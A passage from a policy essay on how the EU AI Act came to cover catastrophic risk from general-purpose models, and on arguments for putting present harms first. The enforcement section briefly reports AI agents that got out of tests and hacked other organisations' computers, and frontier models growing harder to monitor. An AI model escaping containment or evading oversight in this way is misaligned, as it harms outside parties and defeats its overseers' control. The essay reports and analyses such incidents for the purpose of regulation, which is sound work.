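The company would therefore have had to tell users, including anyone trying to make a biological weapon, that they were talking to a computer. In June 2023, Breton likewise listed ChatGPT among the systems that would only have to meet transparency duties. If a bank had built a credit-scoring service on the model, that service would have been classified as high-risk, but the model's knowledge of viruses would have been irrelevant to the assessment.

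The definition of intended purpose causes the difficulty. Article 3 defines it as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", as shown by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. Providers must consider misuse when they manage risks, but only if the system is already classified as high-risk for some other reason.

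In the same non-binding guidelines, the Commission takes a stricter view of general-purpose systems than the 2021 draft might suggest. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, officials will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. A general chatbot could therefore be classed as high-risk because employers might use it to screen CVs, but not because it could help design a pathogen, which is not on the list of high-risk uses.

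### Did the drafters reject catastrophic risk?

Little in the documents suggests that this gap arose because the drafters considered catastrophic risk and rejected it. Neither the White Paper nor the memorandum argues that an AI catastrophe is impossible, unlikely or unimportant. They also record no measure against catastrophic risk that the drafters could have dropped or delayed, so the draft does not meet the test for displacement. A separate claim is that a method based on use cannot deal with a danger that exists before anyone has chosen a use.

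The drafters took the risk of mass casualties seriously when it came from a use they could name. They classed AI safety components for road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk because a failure could endanger people's lives "at large scale". Cascading failures in a power grid might well meet California's definition of a catastrophe, and the use-based rules covered them from the start.

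They did, however, limit the high-risk list to uses whose dangers had already appeared or seemed "likely to materialise in the near future". An official who applied this standard in 2021 would probably have left out AI-designed pandemics, even if they could easily have been described as a use. The Commission defended the limit as a way to avoid needless burdens on business. The limit favours harms that are near and well evidenced, so it ranks catastrophe lower without dismissing it.

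The drafters seem not to have considered loss of control at all. The White Paper stated that "humans determine and programme the goals" that an AI system pursues. That description suited much of the software of 2020 but fits today's AI agents badly, since they can behave in ways that nobody programmed. The White Paper did recommend human oversight, including a stop button in driverless cars, but only for high-risk applications.

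The claim about the method has much better support, because it follows from the legal definitions regardless of what the drafters believed. The obvious step for a drafter in 2021 who was terrified of engineered pandemics would have been to ban systems "intended for designing pathogens as weapons". No company would advertise that purpose, so the ban would have missed every general model that could design such pathogens without being built to do so. Covering those models would have required a rule based on capability.

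Lawmakers have since added a rule of this kind to the prohibited tier, though for a present harm. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, bars companies from releasing systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers a system with other purposes if its "design, training, architecture, capabilities" or features make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks reasonable safeguards. The same wording could apply to a model that gives instructions for making a pathogen. Lawmakers would still have to name the danger in advance, and the rule would apply to developers only once they released the system, not while they were testing it.

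## How did catastrophic risk get into the EU AI Act?

The AI Act that became law in 2024 contains rules for general-purpose AI models that the European Commission had not proposed in 2021. The rules apply whatever people use the models for, and the strictest apply only to the most capable models. Negotiators added the rules between 2022 and 2024, and nearly lost them in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy argued that companies should regulate their own models.

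### The first additions

Most EU laws need the agreement of both the Council, where ministers from the member governments sit, and the European Parliament. The Council acted first on the AI Act. In May 2022, under France's presidency, governments discussed a definition of general-purpose AI systems that covered software for tasks such as image and speech recognition, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Ministers adopted a formal position on 6 December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They wanted some of the high-risk requirements to cover general-purpose systems that companies might build into high-risk systems, according to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). They left the details to a later legal act, which the Commission would write after a consultation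 and an impact assessment.

The Council was still thinking about AI in terms of its uses. Ministers cared about general systems because an employer might end up using one to screen CVs. They also excluded military, defence and national security purposes, as well as AI systems used solely for research and development. A similar exclusion for models in development is now part of a dispute over the Act's scope.

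Parliament went further in May 2023, when its committees agreed a text that placed duties on developers of every "foundation model", meaning one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023), developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, before and during development. They would also have had to check their data for bias, meet cybersecurity and sustainability standards, and register each model in an EU database. The full Parliament adopted its position that June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Members also proposed an independent AI Office in Brussels.

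Parliament had accepted that a model could need rules before anyone chose a use for it. But the duties it proposed were the same for all foundation models, and most of the risks it listed had already worried the Commission in 2020.

### Three governments against rules for models

By the autumn of 2023 negotiators had agreed to sort models into tiers, with stricter controls on the most powerful, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. France, Germany and Italy then circulated a joint "non-paper", an informal negotiating document, which Table.Media (2023) covered on 20 November in *Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models*.

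In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), Italy, France and Germany insisted that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such", and argued that the risks lay in how people apply AI systems. The Commission had relied on this principle in 2021 to choose which uses to regulate. The three governments now used it to argue against binding rules for models.

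They called their alternative "mandatory self-regulation". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing what a model can do, where it fails and how it performed in bias studies and red-teaming. Everything else would go into codes of conduct based on principles from the G7 group of rich democracies. Developers would face no penalties at first, but officials could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and an impact assessment supported the change.

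The principle fails for a model that could help someone make a virus, because the person applying it is the attacker, who will not follow the rules. The developer is best placed to find that ability and block it before release. The three governments partly conceded this, since they wanted the codes to protect models "against abuse".

Their stated reasons were innovation, competition and a dislike of "un-tested norms". Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, described the paper as a U-turn made under pressure from domestic AI companies. At the time, the best-known European developers of such models were Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

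The three governments failed to prevent two tiers of duties for models, which had been their main demand. The deal that negotiators reached on 9 December 2023 had two tiers, and the duties were legal obligations backed by fines. But the governments did get some of what they wanted. Taylor Wessing reported that the Commission's compromise text kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. Companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The final Act also delayed the Commission's power to enforce the model duties until a year after they began in August 2025, so in practice there were no sanctions at first.

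In the paper, the three governments tried to narrow a measure under negotiation for the most capable models. They did not argue that present harms deserved the attention instead, so the paper probably does not count as an attempt at displacement. Parliament's version of the model rules also covered bias, so the paper threatened protections against both kinds of risk.

### How the model rules work

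Every provider of a general-purpose model must document technical information about it, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties.

The Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. Unlike California's law, the definition sets no minimum number of deaths.

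A regulator cannot easily measure "high-impact capabilities", so lawmakers added a shortcut. The European Commission's *Article 51* web page gives the current text, under which a model presumptively has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

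where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations and fall just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens it would need about 1.2 × 10^25 and cross it. The count also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, according to the recital (an explanatory passage at the start of an EU law) that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

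A developer can estimate training computation before the model exists, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Better algorithms can produce a capable model with less computation, and lawmakers said in the same recital that the threshold should change over time. It was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the model's size, the quality or size of its data set, and the kinds of input and output it handles. A tool trained only on biological sequences would probably fall outside these rules, however useful it was to someone designing a pathogen, because it is not a general-purpose model.

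Article 55 sets out what the provider of a systemic-risk model must do. The developer of a general model that could help design a pathogen had only a transparency duty under the 2021 draft. Now, if the model counts as posing systemic risk, the developer has to:

- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
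- protect the model and the computers that hold it from attackers.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, although Parliament had wanted an independent body. The office must keep companies' trade secrets confidential, so outsiders may not be able to tell how good an assessment was.

None of these articles mentions weapons or loss of control. Both appear in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, which helps courts and officials interpret the law but creates no duties by itself. Lawmakers named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same sentence covers bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. It ends with chain reactions that could affect "up to an entire city", which would meet California's definition of a catastrophe but not Grey and Segerie's.

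Lawmakers attributed this list to "international approaches", and much of it closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 adopted in October 2023 through its "Hiroshima process". In their own paper, France, Germany and Italy had recommended the Hiroshima principles as a basis for voluntary codes. Catastrophic risk entered the Act so late partly because governments had only just agreed on terms to describe it.

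### The Code of Practice

The Act's requirement to "assess and mitigate" risks is vague, so independent experts spent most of a year turning it into guidance that companies could follow, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused.

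The chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks**, such as making it much easier for a malicious person to carry out an attack.
- **Loss of control** over the model itself.
- **Cyber offence**, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on a power grid.
- **Harmful manipulation**, where someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

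For each risk, the company decides in advance how much it will accept, tests the model, and either holds it back or adds safeguards if the risk is too high. It sends the AI Office a report before release. It also has to report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, from two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for incidents such as breaches of fundamental-rights law.

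Fundamental rights get weaker protection when companies assess risks in advance. A signatory must consider whether its model could endanger these rights, but then decides for itself whether the danger counts as systemic. If it decides that bias is not systemic, it can skip the full assessment for bias. Earlier drafts were stricter, with large-scale illegal discrimination on the compulsory list until March 2025, when the drafters moved it to an optional one.

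One reasonable argument for the change is that systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, while even a small, old model can discriminate. But lawmakers put fundamental rights in the definition of systemic risk and bias in the recital, and a bias in one popular model can spread to thousands of products. This may be a less familiar kind of displacement, in which a present harm loses its place on a list that catastrophic risks now dominate. It is hard to be sure that a preference for catastrophic risk was the cause, because the drafters could also assume that the Act's high-risk tier would deal with discrimination in hiring, lending and policing. Those duties were due to start in August 2026.

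### The present-harm rules came later

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and Parliament and the Council agreed. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the duties would have taken effect.

| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
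| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission powers to enforce the model duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | August 2026 | Unchanged, except that generative systems already on sale have until December 2026 to mark their output |
| Ban on AI for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |
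| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The EU's main rules against present harms will start more than two years after its rules for models with systemic risk. For hiring, credit and policing, the gap was one year under the original timetable and is now 28 months. The postponed rules also cover algorithms that wrongly cut off someone's health benefits, a case much like the first of Harris's examples.

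The real delay will often be longer, because a company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A vendor of CV-screening software therefore has a reason to start selling its product before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes. This exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

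Lawmakers blamed practical problems for the delay. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were behind schedule, as were the national authorities that would check compliance. They argued that requiring companies to comply anyway would have raised costs too much. The model rules were easier to start on time because they concern a few dozen companies and one regulator, and the Code already existed. Lobbyists had asked for a pause on the model rules too, but did not get one.

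The European Union certainly delayed a live measure against present harms, as the test for displacement requires. But nothing in the amending law suggests that it preferred to work on catastrophic risk, and the same law added a ban aimed at a present harm. Cost and a lack of readiness better explain the delay.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and other information (Springlex, *Article 91*, 2024) and evaluate a model itself. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can require safeguards. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93* web page). It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

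Two days earlier, the Commission had opened a channel for complaints against model providers. It is for businesses that build their own systems on someone else's model (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026), so people whom a model has injured cannot use it.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission asked how they secure their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. It separately pressed providers that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

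By then companies had disclosed several incidents in which AI agents got out of tests and into other organisations' computers. The Commission admitted that OpenAI had failed to submit a report required under the Act about a May incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The duty to report was already in force in May, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

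In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The following month it sent both companies more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed, according to a spokesperson cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

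Requesting information is a slow way to enforce a law whose most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. In September, Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, had told Soares's readers that such requests were necessary but insufficient. In November, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders to ask for the full range of enforcement measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about training computation and test results.

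### Does the Act reach models still in testing?

The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act's text gives this some support. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use, and according to Recital 110 such risks can arise at any point in the model's life.

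The definition of a general-purpose model, however, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around the moment of sale or first use. He said experts have no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

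If a company has already released a model in Europe and the model breaks out of a later test, there should be little dispute that the duties apply, because the model is on the market. The case is less clear if the company means to sell the model but hasn't released it. The Commission reads the duties as beginning with training, while under the narrower reading they begin on release day and anything earlier counts as research.

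It is hardest to tell whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. In its 2024 answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission said that a model can count as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal use, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk. A company that ran such a model as an internal coding agent in its Paris office might therefore be covered. Coverage is much more doubtful for a test in an American data centre, even if the agent then breaks into a server in Europe, because the Act ties "putting into service" to use within the EU.

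Even if the Commission is right, withdrawing a model from the market achieves nothing if the model was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the offending model and moved to another. Pandit wants regulators to specify what safeguards they could demand, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed the problem. Parliament's 2023 text would have made this easier, because it expressly required developers to reduce risks throughout development. The Commission now has to reach the same result by interpretation, and lawyers do not agree that it can.

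## What reasons do officials give for putting present harms first?

Two European politicians gave their reasons in the summer of 2023, between the one-sentence statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit. Academics and the journal *Nature* gave other reasons around the same time.

Three of these reasons could justify ranking catastrophic risk below present harms when governments divide money, staff and legislative time: catastrophe is very unlikely, lawmakers are accountable for today's problems, and present harms are easier to prove and put right. But each depends on a further premise that is open to doubt. The arguments about who controls AI policy and about building protection against larger dangers support only adding present harms to the agenda, not ranking them first.

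### Catastrophe is unlikely

In June 2023 Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president who oversaw EU technology policy, told the BBC that a risk of extinction might exist but that "the likelihood is quite small". She thought it more likely that AI would discriminate against people, for example when a bank uses it to decide on mortgages or a local authority uses it in social services. The Daily Friend headline *EU official dismisses threat of AI* (2023) overstated her view, since she had said the risk might exist.

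She seems to argue that extinction is improbable, discrimination is probable, and governments should deal with the more probable harm first. The last step is the weak one, because it leaves out how bad each harm would be. A family insures its house against fire even though it is much more likely to lose an umbrella.

The usual way to take account of both likelihood and severity is to multiply them. Suppose that AI is certain to harm 100,000 people and also has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive:

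- Certain harm: 1 × 100,000 = 100,000 people harmed
- Possible catastrophe: 0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 expected deaths

The second figure is 80 times the first, even if a death counts as no worse than a refused mortgage. The two would be equal if the probability of catastrophe were 1 in 80,000. If a death counts as 100 times as bad as the average present harm, they would be equal at 1 in 8 million. A probability that people might call "quite small" could still be well above both of these thresholds.

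The sum does omit the fact that present harms recur, which helps Vestager's case. If AI harms 100,000 people every year and the 0.1% chance of catastrophe covers the next 80 years, then 8 million people are harmed over that period, the same as the expected number of deaths from catastrophe. The comparison then depends on how much worse death is than the average present harm. A probability of catastrophe is therefore hard to use without a stated time period.

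The main objection to such calculations is that nobody knows the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, examine how a forecaster might justify an estimate. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ enormously.

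Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38%. In a population of 8 billion, those chances equal 240 million and about 30 million expected deaths. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

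Estimates in other surveys also vary. In 2023 more than 1,300 AI researchers answered a question about the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. The organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience a slightly different question and got a median of around 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience had chosen to attend, so it was not representative. Wording also matters, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts give substantially different answers when researchers frame the question differently.

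Track records do not help much in choosing between the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who matches the first but never gives a probability below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Under a common scoring rule, telling the two apart with confidence would take something like a hundred million forecasts. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends forecasts on the grounds that they show who makes accurate predictions about AI progress. Forecasts of benchmark results and other milestones can show this, and Narayanan and Kapoor also think those worth making, but nobody can build a track record of predicting extinctions.

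Officials are no more consistent. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of disaster at 15% and called that optimistic. Vestager gave no number, so it is impossible to tell how far they disagreed.

I think this objection does serious damage to the sum, but it does not rescue Vestager's argument.

An official who ranks catastrophe lower because it is improbable needs good grounds for a probability below roughly 1 in 80,000, and such a figure is as hard to justify as 3%. If the official gives the superforecasters' median only a one-in-ten chance of being right and otherwise assumes no risk, the probability is still 0.038%, which means about 3 million expected deaths.

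The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the lower its probability must be before governments can ignore it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he uses commercial aviation as a benchmark. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight. Price suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out our species.

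The comparison is incomplete because AI has no equivalent of a flight. The limit would mean something different if it applied to each new model, each year or each century. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people also comes to only 800 expected deaths, far fewer than the 100,000 people harmed in the example. Price's limit is therefore a guide to when officials should start taking a risk seriously, but it does not show that the risk should come before present harms.

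Price anticipates the objection that people could use tiny probabilities of enormous disasters to forbid almost anything, and replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that claiming a probability does not make it credible. Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to set the danger aside, since a mistake could kill everyone, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to restrict people's freedom, since a democratic government must be able to justify its restrictions to the people who bear them.

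Both can be right about different measures. A small public team that tests models for dangerous knowledge costs little and restricts nobody, so a modest chance of catastrophe is enough to justify it. A ban on releasing models for anyone to download would heavily burden particular companies and researchers, who could fairly ask for better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

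### Lawmakers answer for what people face today

Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, was one of the members steering the AI Act through the European Parliament. In July 2023 a journalist asked him whether he shared the fear of extinction voiced by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Benifei said that these risks "are there" and that people should neither underestimate nor "over-debate" them (Vanham and Gordon, 2023, *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'*). But he said people's real problems lay elsewhere, and he objected to the debate "if it distracts" from them. His examples included mass surveillance with biometric cameras, predictive policing, defamatory deepfakes and discrimination in hiring.

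Benifei argues that elected lawmakers should work on the problems their constituents have, and that their constituents' problems with AI are surveillance and unfair treatment. His argument does not assume that catastrophe is improbable.

But lawmakers do not usually follow this rule. They write safety rules for nuclear power stations and dams on behalf of constituents who have never lived through a meltdown or a flood. Benifei's own bill covered AI in critical infrastructure, largely to prevent accidents that had not happened. Parliament had also just voted to extend it to foundation models that nobody had yet used. The 8 billion people in the sum are all alive today, including everyone who could vote for him.

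His view also has an electoral explanation. Voters who are turned down by a bank can complain to politicians, but politicians get little credit for preventing a pandemic. This may explain why legislatures neglect rare disasters, but it doesn't justify doing so.

A better version of the argument rests on urgency. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the extinction statement as soon as it appeared. They thought most signatories expected runaway AI to require a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. If so, they argued, governments should give more weight to harms already happening that they can reduce now; if the signatories instead believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres.

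The argument from urgency supports putting present harms first only if dangerous systems will take longer to arrive than the laws and institutions needed to deal with them. The EU's rules for hiring software will have taken more than six years to get from proposal to application, and even its rules for AI models took more than three years to become enforceable. A legislature that works at this speed cannot wait to act until a danger is a year away. Early choices can also limit later ones, as Price notes, citing Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh.

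### Present harms can be proved and put right

Lazar and colleagues also urged governments to focus on "the things we can study, understand and control", meaning existing AI systems, their immediate successors and the institutions around them. The Commission had applied a similar standard to its high-risk list in 2021.

The courts provide the clearest case for putting present harms first. A man jailed because of a false facial recognition match can sue, offer the photographs and arrest record as evidence, and be awarded money. Nobody can sue over an engineered pandemic that has not happened, and the courts might not survive a large enough catastrophe.

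But present harms are not always so easy to prove. The jailed man at least knows that something happened to him, while a job applicant may never find out that software rejected her application. The Commission had already raised this difficulty in its White Paper.

The standard of proof used in courts is also probably the wrong one for deciding whether to prepare for a disaster. Price contrasts criminal courts with emergency departments, a comparison borrowed from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent, while emergency departments investigate many patients who turn out to be healthy to avoid missing a heart attack. Each standard reflects which mistake would be worse. If wrongly ignoring a catastrophic risk could kill billions of people, officials should act on much weaker evidence than a court would need.

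Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster seals, had warned about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, they advised a delay because of the cold. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management was aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100, and neither figure came from large trials.

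Price admits that the analogy is imperfect. The Thiokol engineers were judging a part they knew well on a particular cold morning, while scientists who worry about AI are mostly judging systems that do not exist yet, and other leading scientists disagree with them.

The lack of a remedy after a catastrophe also counts against ranking present harms first, because it is a reason to put more effort into preventing one. If a government fails to prevent a wrongful arrest, by contrast, a court may still be able to compensate the victim.

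The argument is strongest when it concerns what a particular measure would achieve. The earlier calculation compared the total harm from each danger, but a minister with a budget needs to know how much harm the money would prevent. Suppose a team of inspectors could protect 50,000 of the 100,000 people. Spending the same money on catastrophic risk would save 80,000 expected lives if it lowered the 0.1% chance by one hundredth of its value, but only 8,000 if it lowered it by one thousandth. The inspectors' results can be checked, but nobody knows which of the other two figures is closer to the truth.

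A minister could reasonably choose the inspectors on that basis. But a government that funded only what it could already measure would never pay for the research and testing that might make catastrophic risk measurable.

### The powerless are harmed, and the powerful set the agenda

Vestager worried about people who lose out because of their gender, colour or postcode. Such people seldom have lobbyists. *No need to wait for the future*, by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, says that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" does these people a disservice.

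In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand, in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They said that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price). According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors also complained that the doomsday story encourages countries to race to develop AI and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

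Lazar and colleagues had made a similar complaint about the extinction statement. In their view, the company heads who signed it were best placed to use AI to gain wealth and power, and were calling for rules that would strengthen their position. They warned against people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters".

Seth Lazar then wrote an editorial in *Science* with Alondra Nelson, who had been acting director of the White House science office and helped launch the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. According to Lazar's summary on his laboratory's website, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they opposed a narrowly technical approach to safety and called for a "sociotechnical" one, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For instance, an engineer can test hiring software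 for bias but may not notice that the managers who are supposed to overrule it never do.

People can take the sociotechnical approach without ranking catastrophe lower. In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a meeting of AI safety researchers and specialists in fairness and accountability. Its stated aim was to reduce "present and future harms", according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, which builds on the *Science* editorial, also finds considerable overlap in what the two groups want.

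*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes a harder line on who should decide. It objects that researchers and the media ask an "unrepresentative set of elite technical developers and experts" how to solve society's problems with the products those people make. It also gives a practical reason to consult specialists in the safety of whole systems. Disasters in complex systems usually have social as well as technical causes, so a government that ignores these specialists is more likely to face a disaster.

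These are good reasons to change who advises governments, but they do not show that the danger is small. A warning may be true even if it benefits the company head who gives it. Price points out that people whose interests are at stake often attack the motives of people who give warnings, and says decision-makers should ignore such attacks unless they affect the credibility of the advice. Many signers of the extinction statement were academics with no AI company to promote, and Hinton had left one so he could speak out.

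Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction gave technology executives their influence. Executives have long dominated policy discussions in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies used their influence to play dangers down. A company that exaggerated the dangers of its product would invite regulation. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the organisation behind the pause letter, but the historical point is fair. It also fits the reported lobbying behind the French, German and Italian paper of November 2023.

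Their reply leaves out the possibility that a large company might welcome expensive safety rules because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Officials can guard against this by checking who drafted a rule and whom it would exclude, while still taking the underlying risk seriously.

Officials could also include concern for the powerless in the sum by counting each present victim ten times over, because these people are worse off and find it harder to get a hearing. The 100,000 would then count as a million, which is still well below 8 million. Poor people would also be among the victims of a catastrophe, and would probably be less able to protect themselves. Their lack of power is a strong reason to guarantee them a place on the agenda, but not to give catastrophe a lower priority.

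### Fixing present harms builds protection against larger ones

By April 2024 Vestager had a different argument. She said in an interview that AI posed "individual existential risks" when it made decisions about jobs, loans and medical treatment, using "existential" much as Harris did. Dealing with these risks first, she added, would give governments "a much better go" at threats to humanity, according to Axios' *AI is repeating A-bomb's story, says EU tech overseer* (2024). This argument could persuade someone who thinks catastrophe is quite likely.

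Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" route is the fullest account of how present harms might lead to catastrophe. In an imagined 2040, criminals have taken over badly secured household devices, deepfakes have destroyed trust in the news, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets collapse, disinformation makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. If governments had secured the devices and dealt with the deepfakes years earlier, the same attack might have caused only a short disruption.

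Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that recovery would be impossible, since most countries recovered from the worst of it. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to develop better monitoring and computer simulations, thereby conceding that they are not yet available.

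Work on present harms might also give governments useful practice. Lazar and colleagues asked why anyone should trust governments to handle future AI if they would not do the hard work on existing AI. Some technical methods carry over as well. Kasirzadeh's example is interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, which began with concerns such as unexplained decisions and now also serves research on existential risk. Brauner and Chan likewise argued in their *Time* article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, that work on current problems could help prevent extinction.

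But many measures help against only one kind of risk. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic language from training data, which might do nothing about existential risk. The table lists more examples.

| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remove bias from training data | Can make hiring and lending tools fairer | Probably none |
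| Let people appeal against automated decisions | Gives victims a remedy | None |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | None | Makes it harder to build an AI-designed virus |
| Protect the most capable models from theft | Little | Keeps dangerous abilities from criminals and hostile states |
| Secure power grids against hackers | Prevents some outages | Limits the damage from a major attack |
| Test models before release | Can reveal bias | Can reveal dangerous knowledge, if testers look for it |
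| Require reports of serious incidents | Helps regulators find victims | Can give early warning of loss of control |

A government that took only the measures in the first two rows would be no better prepared for an engineered pandemic. The measures in the last three rows fit Vestager's argument much better, but they address both kinds of risk, so they are no reason to leave catastrophe until later.

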